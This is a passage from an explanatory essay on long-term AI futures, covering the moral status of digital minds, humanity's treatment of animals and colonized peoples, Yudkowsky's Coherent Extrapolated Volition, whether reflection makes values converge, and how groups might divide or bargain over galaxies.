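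Carlsmith is more open than most people to tolerating agents that might not be conscious. He cares about consciousness, but he doubts our current concept of it is clear enough to decide who has rights. He fears it may be discarded, as chemists discarded phlogiston, the substance they once believed was released by burning. He imagines aliens who look at human brains and declare that humans lack "schmonsciousness" because their minds don't monitor themselves in the precise way the aliens consider important. We would not want to lose our rights for that reason. He also notes that the reasons for cooperating with a capable agent depend little on whether it feels anything. Given this confusion, he would err on the side of including too many beings.

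He admits that this is hard to apply. Thermostats shouldn't get the vote, but he can only suggest rough criteria for where to draw the line, such as having goals of one's own, thinking in sophisticated ways and being the kind of agent that others could cooperate with. Including too many beings can also cause problems. The critic of boundaries points out that someone could run huge numbers of copies of the simplest program that qualified for protection. If each copy had the same claim as a person, whoever owned the most computers could crowd everyone else out.

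The opposite mistake might be easier to make and harder to notice. Carlsmith expects that people will be able to create suffering minds on a personal computer. A liberal who respected the privacy of the home would then face something like the problem of the child-eaters in any home, and many people would not recognize the victims as victims.

### How people have treated weaker minds

Carlsmith describes the ethics that liberals profess, but how they treat those who can't resist is better evidence of what powerful people would do. The largest body of such evidence concerns animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, about ten for every human alive, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Roughly nine in ten of them are chickens.

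Farmed animals have also taken the place of wild ones. In *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues estimated that the world's livestock mammals weigh about 630 million tonnes, wild land mammals about 20 million, and wild sea mammals about 40 million. Livestock therefore weigh about ten times as much as all wild mammals and about thirty times as much as those on land.

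Few of the people responsible hate chickens or want to harm antelopes. They want cheap meat and grazing land, and they give little weight to the animals' wish to avoid pain or keep their habitat. In this respect the comparison with a paperclip maximizer is uncomfortably close. Carlsmith remarks that many human and animal lineages have died out for lack of land, though wanting to use land differently sounds like a mild dispute.

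The record on animals is strong evidence that people can live with enormous harm to weaker minds when it is routine and out of sight. One character in *Three Worlds Collide* predicts that people would respond to the deaths of the alien children in the same way. They would be outraged for a moment, then weigh what a rescue would take and get used to the deaths. The animal record is weaker evidence about how AI-assisted people would treat other humans. Animals cannot argue, sign treaties or join a political party, and most people have never believed that animals hold the rights that liberalism protects. People also don't farm animals for the sake of having as many as possible. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, which would have no interest in a substitute for paperclips, many meat buyers might happily switch to something that tasted the same, cost less and involved no animals, and AI could help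 invent it.

The British conquest of Tasmania shows what can happen to the weaker side when it can speak. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island when British settlers arrived in 1803. As sheep farms spread over the hunting grounds in the 1820s, the two sides began killing each other, and Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists. The governor, George Arthur, declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent about 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a long line to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people. The line caught almost nobody, but over the next few years a government agent persuaded most of the survivors to move to a smaller island, where many died of disease. By 1847 only 47 of the exiles remained. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend largely from women who lived with seal hunters on other islands.

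Britain had liberal norms by the standards of the day. In 1830 the minister for the colonies, George Murray, warned Arthur that a policy of extinction would leave "an indelible stain" on the British government. But Murray was months away by ship, and the settlers wanted the land. British law strongly protected property rights, but it recognized none for the people already living in Australia because it treated the country as having belonged to nobody. The High Court of Australia rejected that doctrine only in 1992.

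The colonization of Tasmania complicates the distinction between invading a country and racing someone to empty territory, because the people who wanted the land also decided whether it counted as empty. Carlsmith says that the word "uninhabited" is really important here, and admits that colonial attitudes are not far away. The galaxies are a better candidate for empty territory, since nobody has yet found anyone living in them, but the question of what counts as empty would return with land on Earth, and perhaps with the computers on which digital minds run. Tasmania shows that a norm against killing and theft can coexist with both if the strong decide whom it protects. It doesn't show that every strong society will destroy a weak one, and frightened settlers at war are an imperfect model for a secure ruler with nothing to fear.

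In the same decades, the same government spent heavily to protect people who could do almost nothing for it in return. British ships had carried more than 3 million Africans into slavery before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Britain then used its navy and diplomats to stop other countries' slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that, over about 60 years, Britain lost an average of 1.8 percent of its national income each year and about 5,000 lives to this campaign. Their figure includes lost trade as well as government spending. For comparison, rich countries gave about a third of one percent of their national income in foreign aid in 2024.

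A paperclip maximizer would never do anything like this unless it led to more paperclips. The campaign is the clearest of these cases of a dominant power giving real weight to the wishes of outsiders, but it was late and partial. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending, all of it to slave owners. Enslaved people had helped to force the issue, most dramatically through a great revolt in Jamaica in 1831.

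Kaufmann and Pape trace the British antislavery campaign to religious reformers who wanted to cleanse their own society of sin, and who often held the balance between closely matched parties in Parliament. Most British politicians had reason to support the campaign even if they didn't share the reformers' convictions, because they needed the reformers' votes. A ruler whose AI systems did the work of voters, soldiers and taxpayers might be as conscientious as any abolitionist, but nobody else would be able to force the ruler to make sacrifices for a moral cause.

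## Would reflection bring people's values together?

Even a ruler nobody could pressure might come to believe in a moral cause. With AI advisers, a person could think about ethics for much longer than any philosopher has, and with fewer mistakes. If everyone who did this ended up with much the same values, it would matter less who held power, and the symmetry worry would be much weaker.

Yudkowsky's writing on ethics offers some support for the hope that reflection would bring people's values together. He argues that when a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer do different things, they aren't disagreeing, because each is just making what it wants. Two people who argue about right and wrong usually share a moral frame of reference, so they are trying to answer the same question and either could be mistaken. He thinks this is true even of a psychopath who, if fully informed, would take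 a pill that would enable them to care about others. Some psychopaths might refuse the pill, but he advises against deciding that another human being is just a different kind of maximizer, with whom there is nothing to discuss.

### Asking what humanity would want

People can share a question and still answer it differently. Yudkowsky's best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV, 2004), allows for this. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would agree on if their values were idealized, and then do that.

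His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knew this and handed him box A would be doing what he asked without helping him.

In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. An AI that can examine Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred really wants.

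The AI would make this kind of prediction for every living person, working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would also predict how they would develop in one another's company, since nobody grows up alone.

The AI would then look for agreement, giving more weight to strong, clear wishes, so one held by 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but not to fill their lives with cheesecake.

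Two days after writing this, he had doubts about building such rules in from the start, because people might have to compromise just to remove a rule that required compromise. He meant CEV only as a first step, through which humanity could choose some other arrangement.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account by Yudkowsky and others, uses pizza to explain what an AI should do when people's idealized values disagree. If nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips but people would disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their toppings. If it found no agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers should suspect that they had chosen a silly definition of idealized values.

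Different tastes in pizza are easy to accommodate, because people can eat different pizzas at the same table. Leaving people alone is harder when they disagree about whether someone may create minds that enjoy being servants. An AI that stayed out of that dispute would in practice side with those who wanted the servants.

### Whose values count?

The programmers could build an AI that followed only their own idealized values. Yudkowsky thinks they should include everyone's, partly because programmers are ordinary people with no special right to decide humanity's future. He also doesn't want to give people a reason to fight over the AI.

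To find a fair rule, he imagines al-Qaeda terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and are honestly afraid of getting it wrong. Neither side could persuade the other to use its values, but each could advise the other to include the whole world. He therefore thinks he should follow that advice himself.

He also asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If they had given it their own values directly, they might have told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. Our values may look just as mistaken to later generations. Carlsmith points out that this gives programmers a reason to idealize their own values, but not to include anyone else's. The case for including everyone has to come from fairness and the wish to cooperate.

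Including everyone is risky because most people might turn out to be selfish. In 2004, Yudkowsky called it a real possibility that only 20 percent of people would be nice after reflection, and that the other 80 percent might support a law letting anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. The selfish majority would lose nothing under such a law. But he thought that programmers who adjusted the result to suit themselves would be taking over the world. At most, he thought, they could appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and switch the AI off if it was terrible.

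The later account gives more power to the people who contributed to the project, who could veto the result through their idealized values. After a veto, the AI would try again, leaving out whatever parts of people would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors vetoed the second result too, the AI would shut down.

Even a fair-looking way of combining values can give a cruel minority too much influence. In one scheme, people bargain over the future knowing that, if they fail to agree, someone picked at random will become dictator. Thomas Cederborg, whom Arbital credits with finding the flaw, considered what would happen if a few people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose they make up 1 percent of the population, the other 99 percent would each create a heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the majority, a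 random dictator then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than no future at all. They would give up almost everything in the bargaining to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't clever enough to build CEV.

Carlsmith objects that Yudkowsky's reasons for including all humans also seem to support including some AIs. By the time anyone could carry out the plan, people might share the world with AIs that were at least as intelligent as humans and whose welfare mattered morally. Excluding them for not being human would be prejudice based on species. If having different values were a reason to exclude them, it would also be a reason to exclude many humans, and in the end perhaps everyone except the programmers.

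Arbital gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of CEV, though it doesn't discuss these AIs. CEV would protect animals anyway if people would decide on reflection to protect them, the idealized values of animals might be horrifying, and animals can't support the project or protest against it. An intelligent AI could do both, so the last reason would favour including it. CEV also includes babies and isolated tribes, even though they can't protest, because leaving them out would be unkind. If kindness is a good enough reason to include people with no power, it is hard to see why it should never be a reason to include an AI.

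A reader of the Arbital page doubts that giving a say only to living humans is the obvious choice. A rich person might want votes to reflect people's present influence, a traditionalist might include the dead, and someone with many children might include future generations. The reader adds that giving everyone an equal say seems poorly suited to avoiding conflict with the researchers, investors and regulators involved, because nearly all of them would lose much of their influence.

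### Why today's agreement might not last

How much CEV could accomplish depends on how much people's idealized values would agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that we shouldn't expect most people to both reach the right view of what makes the future good and be moved to act on it. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of doing both.

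People with very different beliefs already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people may agree on them without agreeing on what matters in the end. One person may think a good life is full of pleasure, and another that it is one in which people get what they want. Both would cure malaria, but with enough technology their plans would diverge.

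Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy for much of the 19th century. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A ruler who didn't need anyone's approval would not face such pressure.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start in the same place and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, whichever directions they choose, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. Advanced technology would make the walk much longer, since people might redesign their own minds or take advice from AIs with very different training and personalities.

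This comparison shows that having similar values now is weak evidence of having similar values later, but it doesn't show that people will drift apart. The typical gap between two walkers who wander at random keeps growing, and is about ten times as wide after a million steps as after 10,000. But the gap stops growing if something keeps pulling both walkers towards the same place, and good arguments might pull people's values together in this way.

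The history of moral progress may be weaker evidence than it looks that reflection brings people's values together. Over the past few centuries, many societies have rejected slavery and come to accept democracy and women's rights. But modern values shaped the people who now judge this to be progress, so their approval is unsurprising. The changes may also have had causes that won't last. For example, liberal societies may have prospered because they made good use of human workers, an advantage that may matter much less once AI can do those workers' jobs.

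Many of the improvements happened because mistreated people organized and protested. Farm animals can't do that, and neither can people who don't exist yet. Someone could design digital minds that never complain, whatever their owners do to them.

Even if reflection would lead everyone to the same values, many people might refuse to adopt them. If you wanted to buy your partner a birthday present, you would probably still buy it even if you suspected that after a thousand years of thought you would give the money to strangers instead. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether the aims are wrong. Forethought expects many people to use AI advisers in the same way. An adviser who wanted to change their minds might find this as hard as explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

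Great wealth might make people more generous, because most people can enjoy spending only so much on themselves. But today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return. They still have things to buy for themselves, and someone who owned a galaxy might find more. A ruler could want ever more shrines to himself, or more galaxies than his rival.

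### With or without moral facts

Forethought's main argument is that convergence looks unlikely whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, reflection could bring people to the same beliefs, but the truth might be strange and demanding. People could also know what was right without caring, just as an AI could. If moral beliefs always motivate people, those who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning the truth, just as someone might avoid a lecture about giving to charity.

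If there are no moral facts, what is good for a person to pursue may depend on that person's own idealized values. People would then find it easier to care about what was right, since it would be based on what they already cared about. But there would be little reason to expect different people to reach the same values.

Even two people who became classical utilitarians could end up like Carlsmith's rival hedonium groups, because they would have to choose the best of countless possible experiences, including many that nobody has ever had. Forethought compares agreeing on one to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. People who weren't utilitarians would also have to decide what else mattered and how much of one good thing was worth giving up for another.

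Such disagreements can add up quickly. Suppose that two people have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each of 20 questions, and that agreeing on one question makes them no more or less likely to agree on the others. Their chance of agreeing on all 20 is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. Real moral questions are connected, so the true figure could be much higher. And a disagreement would be ruinous only if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky believes.

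Moorhouse and MacAskill question the common expectation that, after reflection, humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They argue that if only a tiny range of futures is close to the best, what humans have in common isn't specific enough to lead everyone to it. Something about the world itself would have to draw people there, perhaps a very strong argument or an experience so good that anyone who had it would recognize its value. But either might persuade aliens and AIs too.

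This is a serious challenge to anyone who trusts idealized humans but not idealized AIs. But it assumes that nearly all futures fall far short of the best. If a wide range of futures would be good enough, most humans might reach one of them without fully agreeing, while an AI with alien values might not.

Someone who expects no convergence might decide to seek as much power as possible. Forethought gives a rough calculation against this. Suppose someone holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold over a lifetime. By that person's own values, this might improve the future by about a millionth of what total control would achieve. If values do converge, and a surviving humanity can expect a future worth 10 percent of the best, then raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would do as much good (0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001). Moorhouse and MacAskill think a dedicated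 person could raise it by more than that. But they make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, which is the kind of person the symmetry worry is about.

In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. Some of the arguments in the essay raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent, and after studying them more closely he settled on 5 to 10 percent.

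This figure is an average over possible futures, not the probability of a good one. An estimate of 5 percent could mean a 1 in 20 chance of the best possible future and otherwise nothing of value. It could also mean that the future is certain to be 5 percent as good as the best, which might still be far better than the world today. The figure also doesn't measure how much people would agree, since MacAskill places more hope in a minority who reach the right view and trade with everyone else than in wide agreement.

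### Is there one right way to reflect?

Both CEV and Forethought's argument refer to what people would value after reflecting well. In a 2021 essay about idealized values, Carlsmith doubts there is a single correct way to reflect, even for one person.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who has thought about everything. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world full of tiny mirrored machines and complex patterns of light. Carlsmith asks whether any of it is conscious, and galaxy Joe says, roughly, no. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have become an alien who happens to have started out as Carlsmith.

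More information would not settle this, because the two of them could agree on every fact about the machines and the puppies. Much smaller changes raise similar problems. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists. A generous person who read it might become selfish and feel wiser for it. Someone has to decide whether proper reflection includes reading that book, and the order in which people read books might also affect which values they end up with.

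You could let people choose how to reflect, but they may be torn about that too, or choose badly. You could instead use the method they would choose after reflecting properly, but then you would already need to know what proper reflection is. Carlsmith compares this to saying the best voting system is the one the best voting system would elect. A brainwashed person might also approve of the brainwashing, so being happy with the result doesn't show that the method was good.

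CEV has this difficulty too, because the programmers would have to choose a starting definition. Yudkowsky accepts that their choice could greatly affect humanity's future, and hopes that several different starting points would all lead to good outcomes. A ruler who could choose among many ways of reflecting might be tempted to pick one that would lead them to approve of what they already wanted to do.

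Carlsmith thinks reflection can still be useful. His possible selves might disagree about the mirrored machines, but he thinks few of them would want to spend everything on eating bricks or torturing cats. If nearly all of them rejected something, that would be a good reason for him to reject it too.

### What happens when people reflect

People who do philosophy for a living still disagree about ethics, though none of them has had a million years to reflect or a superintelligent adviser. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 philosophers. Asked what makes actions right, 37 percent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which emphasizes good character. Deontology, which emphasizes duties and rules, drew 32 percent, and consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, drew 31 percent. Philosophers could choose more than one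 answer.

The philosophers agreed much more about the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. 77 percent said they would not enter it, and 13 percent said they would. Yudkowsky and some of Carlsmith's friends disagree about the same question. If value is very fragile, even this much agreement may not be enough, because the 13 percent would choose a life that the majority rejects.

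Some of the agreement may come from people's attachment to the lives they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, only about half chose to leave.

The survey is weak evidence about idealized values. Philosophers build careers on defending distinctive positions, so they may disagree more than other thoughtful people would. People with different theories can also agree about most practical cases. But philosophers are similar in education and way of life, so humanity as a whole would probably be more divided.

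Experience doesn't seem to protect philosophers from arbitrary influences either. In a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that philosophers' judgements about moral dilemmas depended partly on the order in which they read the dilemmas, even when the researchers asked them to reflect first. This fits Carlsmith's worry that the values a person ends up with could depend on the path their reflection takes.

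Experiments on discussion are more hopeful. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2019) asked several thousand people at live events in two countries to judge controversial actions, then had groups of three try to agree on a rating. Groups often succeeded when the people with extreme views were unsure of themselves and someone with a moderate view was confident. The moderates seem to have acted as mediators, so the groups may have found a compromise without coming to share the same values.

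Larger discussions can narrow political disagreement too. In 2019, more than 500 American voters from across the political spectrum spent a long weekend discussing policy, with balanced briefing papers and trained moderators. James Fishkin and colleagues reported that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, compared with a control group.

Discussion among like-minded people can have the opposite effect. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had small groups from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from the more conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex partnerships. Afterwards, members of each group agreed more with one another, but the views of participants from the two cities were further apart. A ruler who reflected only with loyal friends, or with an AI trained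 to share the ruler's views, would be more like these groups than like the voters at Fishkin's weekend.

Arguments can also change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Later, 43 percent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, compared with 29 percent of the others. Campus receipts showed that the share of the meat group's larger food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent, while the other group's stayed at 52 percent. Some people evidently do act on an argument, even when it means a small sacrifice. But most of the students who heard the case against factory farming didn't accept it, and skipping meat at some meals is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a galaxy's resources.

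All of these studies lasted hours or weeks and dealt with familiar questions. They show that reflection can bring people's views closer together when they hear from others who disagree. We can't infer from them whether people would still agree after centuries of changing their own minds and bodies.

### How much agreement is enough?

People would need to agree on a great deal to choose the same best possible future, and neither the arguments nor the evidence gives much reason to expect that much agreement. They would need to agree on far less to rule out atrocities. In the 20-question example, two people had only a 12 percent chance of agreeing on all of them, but a 90 percent chance of agreeing on any one question, such as whether torture is acceptable.

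Partial agreement protects people much better when they share power than when one person rules. If nine people in ten would reject torture after reflection, they could forbid it and enforce the ban. If one person chosen at random ruled the world instead, there would be a 10 percent chance that the ruler would accept torture even after reflection, and the chance might be higher if cruel people were keener to rule. A ruler who would reject torture after reflection might also never reflect, or might not act on the result.

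A majority could still permit an atrocity if it didn't recognize the victims as victims, as the treatment of farm animals suggests. Voters might pass the law Yudkowsky feared, which would let people torture the minds they create, even if every one of them would be horrified to see a human treated that way.

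## Could groups with different values divide the future rather than fight over it?

People who disagree about almost everything already share cities, markets and governments. They manage this partly through tolerance and partly because nobody has ever had enough power to remake the world alone. Carlsmith sees the danger from AI as largely a bigger version of this old problem of balancing power between agents with different values. If several groups still hold power when distant galaxies come within reach, they could bargain over how to divide them. Each group's share would depend on how much it wants as well as how strong it is.

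### How much is enough?

A limited amount of resources can almost fully meet satiable values, while for linear values, twice the resources is always twice as good. Most people probably have some of each, and a simple model shows what happens when such a person becomes very rich.

Suppose a woman divides her income between herself and an ideal, such as saving lives. She spends c on herself and g on the ideal, both in millions of dollars a year. Her satisfaction is a·ln(c) + b·g, where ln is the natural logarithm and the constants a and b measure how much she cares about each. Because of the logarithm, doubling her own spending always adds the same amount of satisfaction, whether she goes from $50,000 to $100,000 or from $50 million to $100 million. Each extra million she spends on the ideal adds b, no matter how much she already spends on it.

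Spending more on herself adds satisfaction at a rate of a/c, which falls as c grows. She therefore spends on herself until that rate has fallen to b, at c = a/b, and gives the rest to the ideal. If a is 10 and b is 1, she spends at most $10 million a year on herself. She gives nothing from an income of $5 million, half of $20 million, and 99 percent of $1 billion. If she cared only a tenth as much about the ideal, she would still give away 90 percent of $1 billion.

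Forethought considers an argument of this kind that great wealth will make people generous. The argument gives a good reason to think that most of the universe will go to whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, but those wants need not be generous. A person might want monuments to herself, or 2,000 years of bliss, which she might think exactly twice as good as 1,000.

A person with strictly linear values also has no reason to split her spare money between causes. If she values a dollar spent on monuments 1 percent more than a dollar spent on other people's welfare, she will spend all her spare money on monuments. At an ordinary income she has no spare money, so her neighbours would see nothing odd. If she got rich, she could come to resemble a maximizer without any change in her values.

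Today's billionaires are the nearest thing to a test. Together they could earn about $800 billion a year in returns, and they give away about $50 billion. There are roughly 3,000 of them, so the average billionaire could earn about $267 million a year and gives away about $17 million. A billionaire with exactly these averages would fit the model only by spending the other $250 million on themselves.

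Hardly anyone consumes that much. Most of the money stays invested, often in companies the owners control, and some of it may go to charity after they die. Billionaires may care about control, winning or their children's inheritance, which the model leaves out. They may also be waiting. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the figures as weak evidence that more wealth won't bring proportionally more giving. They add that within rich countries, richer people may give a smaller share.

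Waiting could change who owns the future. A group that reinvested a 5 percent return every year would be about 130 times richer after a century, while a group that spent its returns would be no richer. People who care about future generations have a reason to save, so altruists might slowly come to own more. But a patient egoist or fanatic would save just as much, and the important decisions may come too soon for differences in saving to matter.

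### Dividing 20 billion galaxies

Suppose two groups could each reach about 20 billion galaxies. The villagers want a peaceful, happy society and don't care what happens in distant galaxies. One galaxy would give them 99 percent of what they want. The builders have linear values and want as many galaxies as possible for some vast project, but they don't care which ones they get.

If the villagers keep the Milky Way and the builders take the rest, the villagers get 99 percent of what they want and the builders get 99.999999995 percent. If they fight with even odds and the winner takes everything, each side can expect only about half of what it wants. Even a much stronger side should prefer the deal. The villagers would gain by fighting only if their chance of winning were above 99 percent, and the builders only if their chance of losing were below one in 20 billion.

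An agent with unchecked power might have odds that good. It would then have no selfish reason to leave the villagers their galaxy, even though it would give up almost nothing by doing so. The bargain also requires the villagers to be willing to ignore what happens elsewhere. If they wanted nobody to be tortured in any galaxy, they couldn't trade away their interest in the other 19,999,999,999.

The case changes if a second group of builders, whose project is worthless to the first, replaces the villagers. An equal division gives each side 50 percent of what it wants, and a war with even odds would give the same on average if it destroyed nothing. A group with strictly linear values doesn't mind the gamble, so peace helps only by avoiding the damage of war. If fighting would ruin a tenth of the galaxies, each side could expect 45 percent from a war, five percentage points less than from a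 peaceful division.

When war would harm both sides, there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states still go to war. Part of his answer was that each side has a reason to bluff about its strength and may not trust the other to keep a bargain after the balance of power shifts. AI could shift that balance very quickly. A group that expected to be helpless in ten years might attack while it still had a chance, even though both sides would be better off with a deal that lasted.

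Forethought expects that superintelligence could make ironclad contracts possible, which would remove much of this problem. The parties would have to set up enforcement before any of them became strong enough to ignore it.

Two linear groups can do better if the same resources can serve both. In Forethought's example, a group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom might create a shared society of beings who are both blissful and wise. If that society achieved 90 percent of the possible bliss and wisdom, each group would get 90 percent of what it wanted, instead of the 50 percent it would get from an even split. But if producing the most bliss requires one very particular arrangement of matter and producing the most wisdom requires another, a mixture may produce little of either.

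Having similar values doesn't necessarily make compromise easier. Suppose Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about nature. Annie has more in common with Bob, yet she may find it easier to compromise with Claudia, because a temple can stand in a forest but nobody can worship only Annie's god and also only Bob's. The rival hedonium groups would be in Annie and Bob's position. This is a problem for anyone who trusts other humans with the future mainly because their values are close to our own.

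The number of people who will have linear values therefore matters. Few people today have plans for distant galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 1,000 held the right altruistic view, such people might make up about one in 100 of those with roughly linear values. If power were evenly spread and everyone else gave up the distant galaxies for little in return, this minority could end up with about 1 percent of those galaxies. That is ten times its share of the population, but people who wanted something else would still get the other 99 percent. The minority's advantage would also shrink if wealth or long reflection led many more people to adopt linear values.

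### Trading across moral views

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the name "moral trade" to exchanges in which people with different moral views each get more of what they think good. On a small scale, a woman who hates littering could agree to recycle if her neighbour, who cares about recycling, stops dropping litter.

Trade can also give a small group far more of what it wants than its wealth would suggest. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Museums and sentimental owners may refuse to sell, but he might still buy most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the other owners would rather have his money.

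The same could happen with the treatment of digital minds. Suppose a majority with 99 percent of all resources runs its economy on digital workers and doesn't care whether they suffer. Treating them well would take 0.5 percent of the majority's resources. A minority that owns the remaining 1 percent and cares deeply about the workers could pay for all of this with about half of what it has (0.99 × 0.5 percent is just under 0.5 percent of the total). The minority could then protect an enormous number of workers without changing the majority's values.

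Some reasons for trade would disappear in a very advanced civilization. Investors today often trade because they disagree about what will happen, for example, whereas everyone in such a civilization might have equally good forecasts. Groups could still have reasons to trade if they wanted different places or differed in how much they cared about getting things soon. They could also have different attitudes to risks that no technology removes, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. AI negotiators could, with little effort, search for deals that people would never think of.

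When people bargain may matter as much as what they want. In the model of the rich woman, the first few million dollars matter a great deal to her, and she might give up any claim on the galaxies in exchange for a long and comfortable life. Once she has that life, only her linear wants are left, and no small offer will satisfy them. This suggests bargaining early, before everyone is rich, but people who do so may sign away things they would later value.

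The rules for collective decisions can also make it harder for groups to divide the future. Under simple majority rule, most voters could ban what a minority values most, even if the ban barely benefited the majority. If only a few people hold power, fewer moral views have anyone to bargain for them, and a single ruler would have nobody to trade with.

### When trade turns into extortion

Suppose Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care about it. If Alice already runs a cruel farm because it makes money, Bob can pay her to treat the animals better, and both gain. But she could also threaten to start mistreating animals unless he pays her. Bob then loses whatever he does, and he would have been better off if Alice had never existed.

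The two cases differ in what Alice would have done if Bob had no money, which outsiders may find hard to know. The majority with digital workers could exploit this uncertainty. Once the minority had shown it would pay for kindness, the majority would have a reason to plan more cruelty than it would otherwise find useful.

Carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose that, by Bob's values, resources spent on misery do 50 times as much harm as the same resources could do good. If 1 percent of all resources went to carrying out threats and the rest to things he valued, the future would be worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, or about half of the best possible. At 2 percent, it would be worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02, slightly worse than an empty universe.

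Forethought works out how different kinds of values would fare if people could bargain freely. Its conclusions are judgements rather than calculations:

| What someone values | With no threats carried out | With a small share of resources spent on threats |
|---|---|---|
| A limited amount of good, minus the bad, is enough, and bad things don't weigh much more than good ones | Probably close to the best future | Probably close to the best future |
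| The same, but bad things weigh much more than good ones | Probably close to the best future | Probably far from it |
| Good things stop adding value after a point, but bad things count separately | Probably close to the best future | Probably far from it |
| Twice the resources are always twice as good | Probably far from the best future, unless other groups' plans happen to fit | Probably far from it, and worse if bad things weigh heavily |

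Satiable values make it easy to share the future, but they don't protect people from blackmail. Someone who would be content with one galaxy may still care a great deal about torture in another, so others could extort them by threatening it.

Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with decent values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Dividing power equally at the start would not prevent this.

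One defence is to become known for never giving in, which leaves blackmailers little reason to make threats. But a blackmailer might not believe this and threaten Bob anyway, and the victims would then suffer so that Bob could keep his reputation. The researcher Tobias Baumann has suggested giving an AI an extra goal involving something harmless, so that blackmailers will threaten that instead. This would work only if they believed that the AI cared about it. Laws against extortion might help more, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would accept and obey them. They also say that they have not studied threats in depth and that little public writing exists, partly because teaching people about the subject could make threats more likely.

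### Are more neighbours good for us?

We gain a lot in ordinary life from people whose values we don't share. The reader who cited population growth as a reason not to fear other people's values makes the same argument about AIs. This reader doubts that 8 billion people would be worse off, even in selfish terms, if they shared the Earth with 72 billion AIs of roughly human ability. Each person's share of power would fall to a tenth, but more minds would produce more inventions and more specialized work, so each person might still command more resources than before.

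The reader admits that newcomers could bring unwelcome cultural changes, but thinks the extra wealth would be worth it. The reader would selfishly choose an America with the values of the 1950s and four times the income per person over the America of the 2020s. But the argument could fail if the AIs were warlike, stayed outside human culture or formed a natural alliance against humans.

Another commenter objected that a smaller share of power could matter a great deal in the very long run, and that slower growth might eventually bring the same technology while leaving us with a larger part of the universe. The reader replied that without rapid progress they would die first. In the earlier model, the commenter's point concerns linear wants and the reader's concerns satiable ones. If someone's income quadruples while their share of the galaxies falls by nine tenths, they are better off in their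 satiable wants and much worse off in their linear ones.

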